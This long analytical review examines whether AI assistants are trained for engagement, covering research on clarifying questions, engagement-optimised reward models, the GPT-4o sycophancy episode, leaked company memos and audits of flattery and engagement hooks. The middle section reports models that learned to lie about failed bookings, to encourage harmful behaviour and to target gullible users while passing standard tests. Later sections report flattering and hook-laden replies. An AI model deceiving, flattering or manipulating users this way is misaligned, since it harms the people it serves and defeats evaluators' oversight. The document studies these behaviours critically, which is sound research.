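Raters normally see a conversation up to some point and compare candidates for the next reply. This puts clarifying questions at a disadvantage, because their benefit comes in later turns that the raters don't see. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) speculates that raters therefore favour "complete but presumptuous" answers. In one of its examples, GPT-4 and Gemini each replied to a question about football without checking which sport the person meant.

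To correct this, Zhang and colleagues had users judge the model's first reply later in the conversation. If the model opens with a clarifying question, the user answers it and the model replies again before the user decides which opening was better. They simulated these users with real Google queries that have several acceptable answers, one for each possible meaning. They ranked each opening by the share of simulated users who ended up with the answer they expected. They broke ties between a question and a direct answer in favor of the direct answer, so that the model would not learn to ask unnecessary questions.

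Llama 3 8B scored 31.5 for accuracy (F1, out of 100) when it had only been trained to imitate examples of clarifying questions. Further training with a conventional reward model, built from single-turn comparisons, left the score at 30.9. Training on the outcome of the longer exchange raised it to 36.5. Two other models also scored highest when trained on the longer exchange, though the conventional reward model helped one of them somewhat.

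Zhang and colleagues also trained models that could either ask or answer, but knowing when to ask proved harder. The version built on Llama 2 was better than chance at answering directly when its direct answer would have been right (62% against 55%). But it agreed with human judgements of which questions were ambiguous only 54% of the time, compared with 52% for random choice.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer conversations. Their researchers came from Stanford, Georgia Tech and Microsoft, which sells an assistant of its own. To score a reply, they had an AI model play the user, simulated several ways the conversation might continue, and averaged the results:

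reward of a reply = average over simulated futures of (task success − length penalty + interactivity score)

The length penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1. A second AI model scores interactivity from 0 to 1.

One example in the paper shows the effect of judging a response too early. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. Response A supplies code immediately, but the code is wrong and adds steps the user didn't request, without saying so. Response B first asks about the user's requirements. An AI judge that scored the helpfulness of the immediate reply rated A higher. Both responses scored zero on immediate task success, since A was wrong and B contained no code yet. The multi-turn reward was much higher for B, because B led to the correct function in simulated continuations of the conversation.

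Wu and colleagues then asked 201 online workers to write a document with an assistant's help, over at least eight turns. The retrained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. One participant praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of". Instructing the original model to ask questions worked less well. People using that version took about 6% longer than with the original, by the paper's figures, and one complained that it kept repeating the same questions.

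The retrained model also asked for clarification when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions, it sought clarification for 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. Users would have a fair complaint if more than one in four of their clear questions were met with another question, and a product team could reject the model for that reason without considering dependence.

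Wu and colleagues describe the interactivity score as a measure of "engagement", a word critics also use for what companies pursue. But they pair the score with a penalty for long conversations, and people in the study finished sooner. Describing a reward signal as a measure of "engagement" therefore doesn't establish that a company is trying to keep people talking.

A more important limit of this research is that its rewards don't measure what the user can do afterwards without help. Zhang and colleagues rewarded a correct final answer, and *CollabLLM* likewise counted a mathematics problem as a success when the final solution was right, regardless of how much the user had worked out. An assistant trained in either way might do a pupil's homework more accurately than before, because clarifying questions help it find out what the user wants. Guiding questions instead get the user to do part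 of the task. To make hints the default for learners, a developer would have to reward something like the pupil's score on the next problem, attempted alone.

### Later attempts to train better questions

Researchers have pursued multi-turn training since then. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) lists projects that train assistants against simulated users. One of them scored whole conversations and found that assistants were better when the simulator was trained on real user messages than when it was an ordinary model told to act like a user. The paper introduces a simulator that also evaluates each reply from the user's point of view. That would make the feedback richer, but it would still reflect a user's judgment in the middle of a conversation.

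Methods for training models to ask clarifying questions have not obviously changed what people encounter. *Let Me Clarify* (2026), published in October, reviews several of them and states that clarifying behaviour "remains scarce in practice". Commercial reluctance could explain this, but so could the difficulty of the problem. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) scored models on whether they resolved what the user meant and how many extra turns they took. One model, K2-Think V2, succeeded relatively often but got a strongly negative overall score because it made conversations too long. The paper also compared ways of prompting models to clarify. Some made models more efficient, while others made them better at working out the user's intent, which the paper describes as shifting a trade-off.

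### Training for engagement on purpose

The clearest published case of a company optimising a chatbot for engagement comes from Chai Research, which runs a companion app where people talk to chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) said they aimed to develop chatbots that "prioritize user engagement to enhance retention".

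They used no raters for their main experiments. They took their labels from what users did:

- A reply counted as good if the user went on writing after it.
- Alternatively, it counted as good if the user did not press the button that requests a different reply.
- A third version required both.

They trained a reward model on millions of these labels. The chatbot then wrote four candidate replies to each user message, and the app displayed the one with the highest score. The company was filtering the chatbot's output without changing the chatbot itself, though the authors saw this as a first step towards retraining it. They compared the three versions over 30 days with the same chatbot without a reward model.

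| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not request another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Other trials lengthened conversations by around 50%. The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 70%, but the largest increase in its detailed results is about 54%, part of which came from switching to a different underlying chatbot.

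The version optimized only for continued conversation lengthened chats the most and improved retention the least. The version optimized to avoid replies that users rejected barely lengthened chats but improved retention twice as much. So even on an entertainment app, where long conversations are much of the product, time spent was a poor guide to return visits. The economics of subscriptions would suggest the same for assistants. A company aiming for retention might therefore choose a signal that looks just like quality control. A label for "the user did not ask for another reply" could come from a team that wanted habitual users or from one that wanted fewer bad answers. In Chai's case, the aim is known because the authors stated it.

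### Models that learned to manipulate their users

Irvine and colleagues measured how long people stayed, but did not examine what a model might learn to do to them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using simulated users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They took a version of Llama 3 that already had safety training and repeatedly let it talk to these users, then trained it on their ratings.

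Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful ways to get good ratings. In one scenario, a booking tool failed but the user couldn't see the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another, users described temptations such as drug use and rewarded encouragement to give in, so the model learned to provide it.

Most people would not reward a chatbot for that, so Williams and colleagues ran a version in which only 2% of the users did, and described those users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them from their background and gave them harmful advice, while treating the other 98% appropriately. It still did so when the background no longer described them as gullible.

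Attempts to prevent this manipulation worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data was more effective, but it sometimes led to a different harmful behaviour. The booking assistant, for example, stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking people out of travelling. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no difference between the manipulative models and the original. When Williams and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning, the text nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

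The experiment shows that targeted manipulation can emerge when nobody has asked for it, but not how often this happens with real people. The researchers used language models to play all the users, designed some of them to reward bad behaviour, and acknowledged that one of the four scenarios was unrealistic. None of the scenarios tested whether a model would learn to make people dependent or weaken their skills. That would be harder to learn because users give a thumbs-up within minutes, months before losing a skill would affect them.

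Companies were already interested in user feedback. Williams and colleagues noted that it costs providers nothing and suits their commercial interests. In 2025 OpenAI trained a GPT-4o update partly on thumbs-up ratings, then withdrew the update because it flattered users. Han, Chen and colleagues reported a live experiment on Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose assistant, in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025).

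Meta's researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a user would put a heart on a reply, which users did for about one reply in a thousand. They chose hearts partly because hearts correlated with retention. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in their second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. People who give more hearts may simply be more likely to return anyway. Still, the choice shows that a developer of a general assistant considered retention when it picked a training signal.

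The researchers then compared three versions of the assistant, each on at least a million real prompts. All three had the same training for helpfulness and safety, but the weight on hearts differed.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

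The tone became more cheerful, and the biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The researchers had chosen hearts as a training signal because of their connection with retention, but the two versions trained on hearts asked about half as many closing questions like "How can I help you further?", and the most heavily trained one sometimes said goodbye before the user had finished. People tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant exchange, so the model learned to end exchanges.

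Han and colleagues treated the repeated goodbyes as a fault that limited how far they could push the method. They also named retention and engagement as goals for future versions, but warned that retention is hard to model because it is such a slow signal. Whether or not Meta later pursued these goals, the paper shows that a large developer of assistants was openly discussing them by 2025.

### What a training method reveals about motive

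Ordinary preference comparisons can make direct answers the default, even when the developer has no motive to increase engagement. The Stanford researchers who saw their model drift away from the way human supporters talk had no subscribers to retain. Their preference labels were machine-made, and a labelling model may pass on the tastes of the company that built it, but they found similar declines in models trained on human choices. Arguing from the default alone that a company wants dependent users therefore overlooks a simpler explanation.

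The simpler explanation doesn't clear the companies, though. The formula works the same way whatever the reward represents, and people choose what it represents. They write the instructions for raters, choose between hearts and helpfulness scores, set the weights, and approve the version that ships. A company that wanted habitual users could keep the ordinary comparisons because it liked the result, and its training runs would look the same as those of a company that had never considered the matter.

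Published research has also made it harder for developers to claim ignorance about flattery and manipulation. Since 2024, it has publicly documented the risk that a model trained on user ratings may learn to exploit the people who give them. A company that still trains on ratings without checking for this is closer to accepting the risk than to overlooking it. The case is weaker for direct answers. Developers have known since at least 2025 that a model can ask more questions and leave people more satisfied, but the questions in that research served to complete the task, and some interrupted people needlessly.

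## Evidence from company statements, post-mortems and leaked memos

A training run looks the same whatever the developer's motive, so evidence of motive has to come from what people at the companies have written and said. The companies published some of this evidence themselves, including OpenAI's account of its worst case of a chatbot flattering users. Reporters and a court case revealed memos and plans that the companies had meant to keep private.

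### The aims that companies publish

In an August 2025 post, OpenAI denied trying to hold people's attention. It said it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and that often "less time in the product is a sign it worked". It added that people whom ChatGPT really helps will want it to do more for them and will "subscribe for the long haul".

OpenAI gave up little by rejecting time spent as a measure of success, since it was not yet selling ads and usually gained nothing from subscribers' long conversations. That makes the statement believable but weak evidence of restraint. Rejecting return visits as a measure would have been stronger evidence, but OpenAI says in the same post that it tracks them. The promise about time became harder to keep once the company began testing ads.

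In the same post, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT shouldn't answer when someone asks whether to break up with their boyfriend. It should instead ask questions and help the person weigh the pros and cons. OpenAI announced this behaviour for high-stakes personal decisions, not for schoolwork or office work. So the company was willing to withhold a direct answer where it thought the decision belonged to the user.

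The October 2026 edition of the Model Spec goes further, adding a principle about supporting users in understanding things and deciding for themselves, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Newsroom America describes this as a default, meaning it applies unless someone asks for something else. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI tells the model to consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences or to a chance to think more deliberately. For example, the model can point out that someone about to send an angry email might regret it, but the decision stays with the user. For homework, this would seem to let an assistant mention that working through the problem is good practice for the exam, but not let it withhold the solution from a pupil who insists.

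Anthropic was more explicit about engagement in the January 2026 edition of its constitution for Claude. It wrote that Claude should not flatter people, or encourage them to use it or rely on it more than is in their interest. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. Anthropic considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to get better at coding.

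Mowshowitz finds the two guides increasingly different, since OpenAI writes rules of action and Anthropic emphasises character. Their positions on dependence are similar, however. Both companies ask what the user would want after thinking about it, and both accept a direct answer as a normal response. This doesn't settle the pupil's case, because an equation alone doesn't show whether the person who typed it wants to learn algebra. When the pupil hasn't said, the response depends almost entirely on the model's default assumption.

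These guides should be read with some caution. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among the things it needed to do, so the guide also serves the company's interests. A rule in the guide also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. The Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, when OpenAI released a highly sycophantic model.

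### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model since May 2024, and OpenAI updated it every few months. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff try out many small changes to the training separately, then combine the promising ones into a single model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

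Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

The combined model then went through the usual checks:

- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good.
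- Safety tests concentrated on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.
- Experts who spent time talking to the model were divided. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody specifically flagged sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. In these tests OpenAI looks at thumbs, at side-by-side preferences and at "usage patterns", which it does not define.

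OpenAI had favourable numbers, but some testers were uneasy. It said it launched "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model".

OpenAI released the GPT‑4o update to everyone between Thursday 24 April and Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

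Selection by a metric is the reading of "deliberately designed" that best fits this case, because nobody seems to have asked for a flattering assistant. A company that wanted one probably wouldn't have withdrawn, within days, a version that its test users had liked, although public complaints gave the company a reason to hurry.

People at OpenAI still had to choose between the testers' doubts and the users' approval, and they went with the users. The company calls this "the wrong call". The admission is credible because OpenAI had little to gain from disclosing that it had overruled its own experts. The title, "What we missed", suggests that nobody could see the risk, yet staff had discussed it, and research on emotional reliance was under way but had not become part of the release process.

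OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to block a release if the model behaves badly, even when A/B tests look good. The second promise implies that good A/B results had strongly influenced earlier release decisions.

### Why GPT-4o came back

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". Many users hated the colder tone. One told Altman on Reddit that the upgrade had "killed off someone" they had come to regard as a friend, according to Schechner and colleagues' *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* (Wall Street Journal, 2025). Within days Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, but without the update OpenAI had withdrawn in April.

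Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reports that Altman said OpenAI would watch how many people used the old model before deciding when to retire it. OpenAI set the retirement date for 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts that at about 100,000 people. If each paid $20 a month, they brought in about $2 million a month, a small sum for OpenAI.

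The episode does not fit either side's account well. A company set on making users attached would not have made the cooler GPT-5 everyone's default. But days before the launch, OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of emotional dependency, and it then sold continued access to GPT-4o to the people most upset at losing it. That comes close to knowingly accepting a harm. The best defence is that adults had asked for the model and that removing it overnight could also hurt them. A psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that losing the chatbot could feel like losing a close relationship. But OpenAI could have addressed that concern with a fixed notice period instead of making the model's future depend on how much people used it.

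When OpenAI developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, it took account of people who missed GPT-4o's warmth and let users choose a friendlier style. An optional setting is easier to defend than a default that flatters everybody. It is still a response to demand, though, and the people who want warmth most may include those for whom it is worst.

### LUPO and the "wow" bump

The Journal's article described how GPT-4o became so agreeable. ChatGPT showed users two responses side by side millions of times a day and recorded which one they preferred. Staff turned these choices into a training signal. People involved in the training told the Journal that OpenAI staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

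Early versions trained heavily this way did not improve much on OpenAI's internal tests of science or reasoning. OpenAI then placed an anonymous version on LM Arena, a public website where people put the same question to two models and pick the better reply. That version did far better than expected. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

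The signals also brought people back. OpenAI displayed its daily active user count on internal dashboards, tracked how much GPT-4o contributed to it, and celebrated the figures at staff meetings and on Slack. One person who had worked on the model told the Journal that the increase in daily users was "like a 'wow' bump".

This is the best evidence so far that a developer of a general-purpose assistant noticed that a training method increased engagement and kept it because it succeeded with users. However, "daily active users" measures how many people used ChatGPT, not how long they spent on it, and the Journal doesn't report the size of the increase. It is also unclear why those people came back. Flattery could explain why a model became more popular without getting better at science. Another possible explanation is that most people use ChatGPT for tasks like drafting emails rather than for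 hard scientific questions, and a model can get much better at those tasks without scoring higher on a reasoning test.

OpenAI's post-mortem describes user feedback as an additional signal in one update, while the Journal reports that users' choices had shaped GPT-4o since before its release. Both can be true, since thumbs ratings and side-by-side comparisons are different data, and OpenAI did list "do users like them" among the things it normally rewards. But someone who read only the post-mortem would think the trouble began with one unlucky combination of changes in April 2025. If the Journal is right, that update added to a problem that was at least a year old and that staff had already complained about.

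OpenAI chose what to admit, and it admitted a mistake that it had already corrected. The Journal's sources are anonymous, and people whose warnings were overruled have more reason to call a reporter than people who are content. The points on which both accounts agree therefore deserve the most trust: OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' approval, some of its own people had misgivings, and OpenAI gave more weight to good results with users than to those misgivings. The warnings about LUPO and the increase in daily users come only from the Journal's sources.

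OpenAI told the Journal that it has since adjusted its training so that user feedback does not have too much influence. A spokeswoman said the company balances feedback with expert review, safety systems and testing, so that ChatGPT can be warm "without it becoming overly agreeable". She did not say how much weight user feedback had before or after the change. Outsiders can check the claim only by testing the model's responses.

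### The break reminders

OpenAI's researchers had studied heavy use before the April update. In autumn 2024 they and a team at MIT analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited 981 people to use it daily for a month. They had suspected that the new, more human-sounding voice mode might affect people's well-being, but it made no difference. As Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in the New York Times's *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), the people with the worst mental and social outcomes were on average those who used ChatGPT the most.

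As a remedy, the safety researchers thought of nudging people in very long sessions to take a break, but they weren't sure how hard to push the product team for it. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed, according to three employees, and the idea lapsed. OpenAI published the findings in March 2025 and introduced break reminders on 4 August, after reports of severe effects on some users.

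It is less clear whether OpenAI knowingly accepted a harm here. There was a warning, but it was not conclusive, because people who are already lonely or unwell may simply use ChatGPT more. There was also a simple remedy, a pop-up reminder. But nobody in this account decided against the reminder, whether to protect usage figures or for any other reason. The researchers hesitated, their colleagues raised scientific objections, and five months passed. A product team judged by its number of daily users has little reason to revive such an idea by itself, but that is an inference from its incentives, not something the employees reported.

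The delay is stronger evidence of neglect by OpenAI than of deliberate design. It is also relevant only to long sessions and emotional use. A reminder to take a break after two hours of conversation would not affect a student who gets an essay in two minutes.

### "Code orange" and "code red"

OpenAI's executives use colour codes to make staff drop other work. The Journal reports two "code oranges" in 2025, one in spring that put more people and money into understanding sycophancy and one in October that was about making ChatGPT grow faster.

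In October, OpenAI executives warned staff that ChatGPT faced intense competition and that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to a New York Times report summarised in Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT*. One of their goals was to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

The target is less sinister than it sounds, because it was modest and didn't cover minutes, messages or dependence. It called for a 5% rise over the last months of the year, while ChatGPT had grown by roughly 6% a month, from 500 million weekly users in April to more than 800 million by December. Such a low target suggests that executives feared a stall.

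The remark about the safer version matters more, because a manager who believes that a safer model attracts fewer people and then asks for more people puts pressure on safety, even if nobody says so. But the remark passed through two newsrooms before reaching Gizmodo's readers, so its exact wording is weak evidence. In the same month, OpenAI announced that it would relax some restrictions, with more "personality" and erotica for verified adults, but also said that it had cut by 65% the share of GPT-5's replies that fell short of its mental health guidance.

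The Journal reports that Altman told staff to pause side projects, such as the video generator Sora, for eight weeks during the "code red" of December 2025, which also delayed advertising. In his memo, he called for "better use of user signals" and said, as an example, that OpenAI "should be at the top of things like LM arena". He also wanted more personalisation, which can go as far as mirroring a person's tone. The other priorities Gizmodo lists, such as faster and more reliable answers, are obvious ways to improve any chatbot.

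In *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, Tangermann took the memo to mean that OpenAI would boost engagement even if that meant more sycophancy. The quoted lines don't go that far. According to the Journal, Altman thinks the company has dealt with the worst effects of training on user signals and can now get the benefits. So he was knowingly taking a risk, since training on the same kind of signal had already gone wrong once. Whether that was reckless depends on how well the new safeguards work, which the memo doesn't show.

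OpenAI's "code red" alarm itself was less significant than the headlines suggested. Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive, called it "a way of forcing company focus" that many businesses use (Fortune, 2025). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) quotes the chief research officer, Mark Chen, making a similar point.

People at OpenAI also disagreed about its priorities, so it is misleading to attribute a single motive to the company. The Journal describes a long dispute between a group around Fidji Simo and Sarah Friar that wanted more resources for ChatGPT and researchers who cared more about reasoning models than everyday chat. Executives also overruled some employees who had asked for more time to improve GPT-5.2 before its release. OpenAI denies that the two priorities conflict, since it sees wide use as the way to spread the benefits of advanced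 AI. The growth camp, if there was one, was winning by late 2025. Its members wanted more people to use ChatGPT and discover what it could already do, an ordinary ambition for people who run a consumer product.

### The "super assistant" paper

An internal OpenAI paper, "ChatGPT: H1 2025 Strategy", is on public record because of the U.S. government's antitrust case against Google. The Department of Justice lists the paper, dated 2 December 2024, among the exhibits. Its exhibit number suggests that Google's side introduced it, and Google had good reason to show the court an ambitious competitor.

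OpenAI planned to turn ChatGPT into a "super assistant" that knows its users and helps with anything a smart, trustworthy person with a computer could do. 9to5Mac's *Court documents reveal OpenAI is coming for your iPhone* quotes the list of everyday tasks, which OpenAI said were "all about making life easier". They include answering a question, finding a home, contacting a lawyer, joining a gym, planning holidays, buying gifts and sending emails. The assistant was also to offer deep expertise in tasks that most people find impossible, beginning with coding.

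In other passages, quoted in The Verge's report (reposted by Digitpatrox as *ChatGPT’s goal is to be a ‘super assistant’*), OpenAI wants ChatGPT to help "with all of your life", at home, at work and on the move. This includes helping people "reflect and wind down" on solo walks. The Decoder's *OpenAI sees human interaction as a competitor to ChatGPT's super assistant ambitions* adds that OpenAI planned two "moats", or defences against competitors, to increase daily use, but the details are redacted. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI counted other chatbots, search engines, browsers and, in the paper's most quoted phrase, "even interactions with real people" as competition.

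A critic can reasonably find that phrase chilling, because a business that competes with human company gains market share when a user stops calling friends. The phrase may also simply mean that some people now ask ChatGPT about spreadsheets or plumbers instead of asking a colleague or neighbour. Strategists commonly define competition as whatever customers would use otherwise. The surviving text fits both readings, though the line about solo walks shows that the plans went beyond practical questions.

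Laptop Mag (2025) quotes the paper's aim of generating "enough monetizable demand" in the first half of 2025 to try new business models in the second, and The Verge quotes its warning that "growth and revenue won't line up forever". OpenAI also counted its freedom from advertising as a strength because it gave the company "flexibility on what to build". Fourteen months later, it was testing ads. By OpenAI's own reasoning, relying on ads would reduce that flexibility.

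Futurism (2025) presented the document as a plan to make people rely on ChatGPT. "Reliance" is Futurism's word and doesn't appear in the passages it quotes. The word fairly describes letting an assistant run one's calendar, just as people rely on a bank to run their payments, but it isn't proof that OpenAI wanted its users to become less able.

### What Google's papers add

The same lawsuit revealed that in July 2024 a Google team considered how to bring its assistant, Gemini, into Google Search. One objective in Google's *Exec Review* was to "drive daily active users" of the Gemini app and its paid version. One option was to add a permanent entry point to Gemini in Search, for "deeper engagement". The team's first principle was to make a product that people find "valuable and delightful to use", and its last was to preserve advertising revenue.

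In notes from that autumn, Google staff recorded that the number of daily users had doubled in less than four months. They tracked how many trial users became subscribers and what share of subscribers stayed. They also left some of the heaviest users of the older Google Assistant out of their estimate of who could be moved to Gemini, because Gemini did not yet meet their needs. This counts slightly in Google's favour, since a team that cared only about user numbers would have had reason to move them anyway.

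Google's papers are useful mainly as a comparison, because they contain the same measures as OpenAI's and come from the company OpenAI was trying to beat. Meta's researchers listed retention and engagement among their future goals in the published paper on training with hearts. If every large developer counts daily users and returning subscribers, as a maker of accounting software would, then counting them doesn't show that OpenAI is unusually manipulative. The difference between companies lies in what they do when these numbers conflict with their own experts' judgment, and OpenAI's record on this in 2025 is unusually detailed.

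The evidence about OpenAI is detailed partly because the company was unlucky. Two newspapers obtained accounts of its internal messages, and its strategy came out in a case against a competitor. A company whose memos stay private will look better by comparison, whatever those memos contain.

### Did anyone plan for users to stop thinking?

No passage quoted from these documents states a goal of getting users to offload their thinking or lose skills. The companies plainly wanted growth. OpenAI describes flattery as a fault in its papers, although it came from a method the company valued and kept.

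OpenAI's strategy paper comes closest to showing that a chatbot was designed to do users' thinking for them. OpenAI wanted people to hand over tasks, and the first on its list is "answering a question". But most of the listed tasks are errands, such as booking a gym membership, and few people become worse thinkers by handing those over. Coding is a harder case because some of the people who hand it over are students on programming courses. OpenAI describes coding as a task most people find impossible, so it was evidently thinking of people who could not code anyway, and the surviving passages do not address students.

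When OpenAI has written directly about thinking on a user's behalf, it has generally opposed the practice. The rule about the boyfriend and the value of human agency are both examples. OpenAI made these statements publicly, knowing that critics would read them. Still, publishing such a rule gives critics a standard to hold the company to, which would be a needless risk if it were secretly pursuing the opposite.

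The private documents that have come out so far don't record a discussion of direct answers, but one could have taken place at any of these companies. The reporters were investigating psychiatric crises and the race with Google, so they had reason to ask about flattery and daily users and little reason to ask about homework. The strategy paper reached the court because of a dispute over search engines, and its redactions cover the passages on how to increase daily use. These gaps are a reason to keep looking, not to assume that such a discussion took place, and no document yet supports the accusation of a deliberate plan.

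LUPO could have made finished answers more common without anyone writing such a plan, as long as users tended to pick them over hints. When Altman asked for better use of user signals, he was in effect asking for more of whatever people pick on the spot, including homework solutions. An internal test in which OpenAI, Google or Anthropic compared hints with finished answers, along with the reason staff gave for choosing between them, would be more revealing.

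## Audits of what assistants say

Few outsiders read a company's internal memos about its assistant's behaviour, but anyone can send the assistant messages and study the replies. Researchers who audit assistants send the same prompts to many models and write a rule for what counts as a fault in a reply. There are usually too many replies for people to read, so another model, called the judge, applies the rule to each one. The researchers then have people label a sample of the replies and check how often those labels match the judge's.

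*DarkBench*, an early audit published by Kran, Nguyen and colleagues in 2025, used 660 prompts to test 14 models for six kinds of dark pattern, including flattery and posing as a friend to keep users. On average, it found the pattern it was testing for in 48% of replies. Those models are now long out of date, and the prompts were synthetic, so they may not resemble what people type.

### How EUDAIMONIA works

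Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, started from real messages. They first wrote a code of conduct for chatbots, after consulting psychologists and safety staff at several AI companies. Their audit covers nine faults that a reader can spot in a single reply. These include flattery, claims to have feelings, engagement hooks, and failing to say that it is an AI when someone treats it as a person. They built the test set in four steps:

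- They took about 1.4 million English messages with which people had opened conversations with ChatGPT, and had a small model pick out some 561,000 that looked like casual chat.
- A series of increasingly capable judges searched ChatGPT's replies for faults. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had 322 messages.
- Other models rewrote messages that had narrowly missed selection, making a fault more likely but keeping the topic and tone. This added 647 messages.
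- Three older models answered all 969 messages. Whenever one of them committed a fault, that fault became something to check for in every model's reply to that message. This brought the total to 3,147 checks.

Each of 26 models then answered every message once, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the replies. The violation rate, the share of checks a model failed, ranged from 13.8% for xAI's Grok-4.7 to 67.3% for Grok-3, which xAI had released 19 months earlier. The open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, which anyone can download, stayed around 60%.

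The table compares an older and a newer model from each developer. The last column comes from a second test with longer conversations, in which a model fails a check if any of its replies breaks the rule.

| Developer | Older model | Newer model | Newer model, longer conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xAI | Grok-3: 67% | Grok-4.7: 14% | 20% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 40% | GPT-6 Astra: 19% | 24% |
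| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: 57% | Claude Opus 5.5: 29% | 43% |
| Google | Gemini 3.0 Flash: 55% | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 34% | 47% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-32B: 55% | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview: 56% | 67% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-Chat: 62% | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 59% | not tested |

A judge made by Anthropic might favour Anthropic's models, so Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judge the same replies. All three judges ranked the models in nearly the same order. Claude may still have scored its own family a few points too high, but not by enough to change the overall results.

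The audit used only messages that had already drawn a fault from at least one chatbot. It's a good way to compare chatbots but a poor way to estimate how often they misbehave in ordinary use, where Huang and colleagues describe such faults as sparse. A rate of 60% therefore doesn't mean that a chatbot misbehaves in 60% of its conversations.

The researchers also sent each message directly to the model, without a system prompt. The ChatGPT and Gemini apps add the company's hidden instructions, which could make hooks more or less common. The researchers wanted casual chat, so they told the judges to discard programming tasks, factual questions and homework. The audit therefore provides evidence about flattery and hooks, but not about whether assistants do people's thinking for them.

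### How often models use hooks

Huang and colleagues define engagement hooks broadly enough to include tactics that foster emotional dependency. Their instructions to the judge list eight kinds, including cliffhangers, attempts to make users feel guilty for being away, invitations to come back anytime, and affectionate closing lines after a purely factual question.

About 510 of the 3,147 checks concern hooks. According to the project's website, *Eudaimonia*, 228 of these are among the 960 checks on unedited messages. Across all the models, Claude Opus 4.6 found a hook in 49.3% of the replies it checked for one. GPT-5.4, given the same replies and instructions, found one in 79.3%.

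The lower figure deserves more trust. When pairs of people labelled 20 replies for hooks, they agreed with each other 95% of the time. Claude's labels matched theirs 82.5% of the time, and GPT-5.4's matched 57.5% of the time, which is little better than chance. But 20 replies is a small sample, and Claude had an advantage because the researchers had revised their instructions until its labels matched their own reading.

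Small changes in wording can also change the verdict. Huang and colleagues paraphrased some of the messages and compared the verdicts before and after. For hooks, the verdict changed in 14 of 36 comparisons, the highest share for any of the nine faults. All 36 comparisons came from two original messages, so the exact share is unreliable. Even so, a gap of a few points between two models on hooks probably means little.

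The gaps between the best and worst models are much larger. Grok-4.7 used the fewest hooks, and more than 50 percentage points separated it from the worst model. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 36.3% of its hook checks. Models evidently differ in how often they use hooks to keep a conversation going, though nobody can say exactly how often any of them does.

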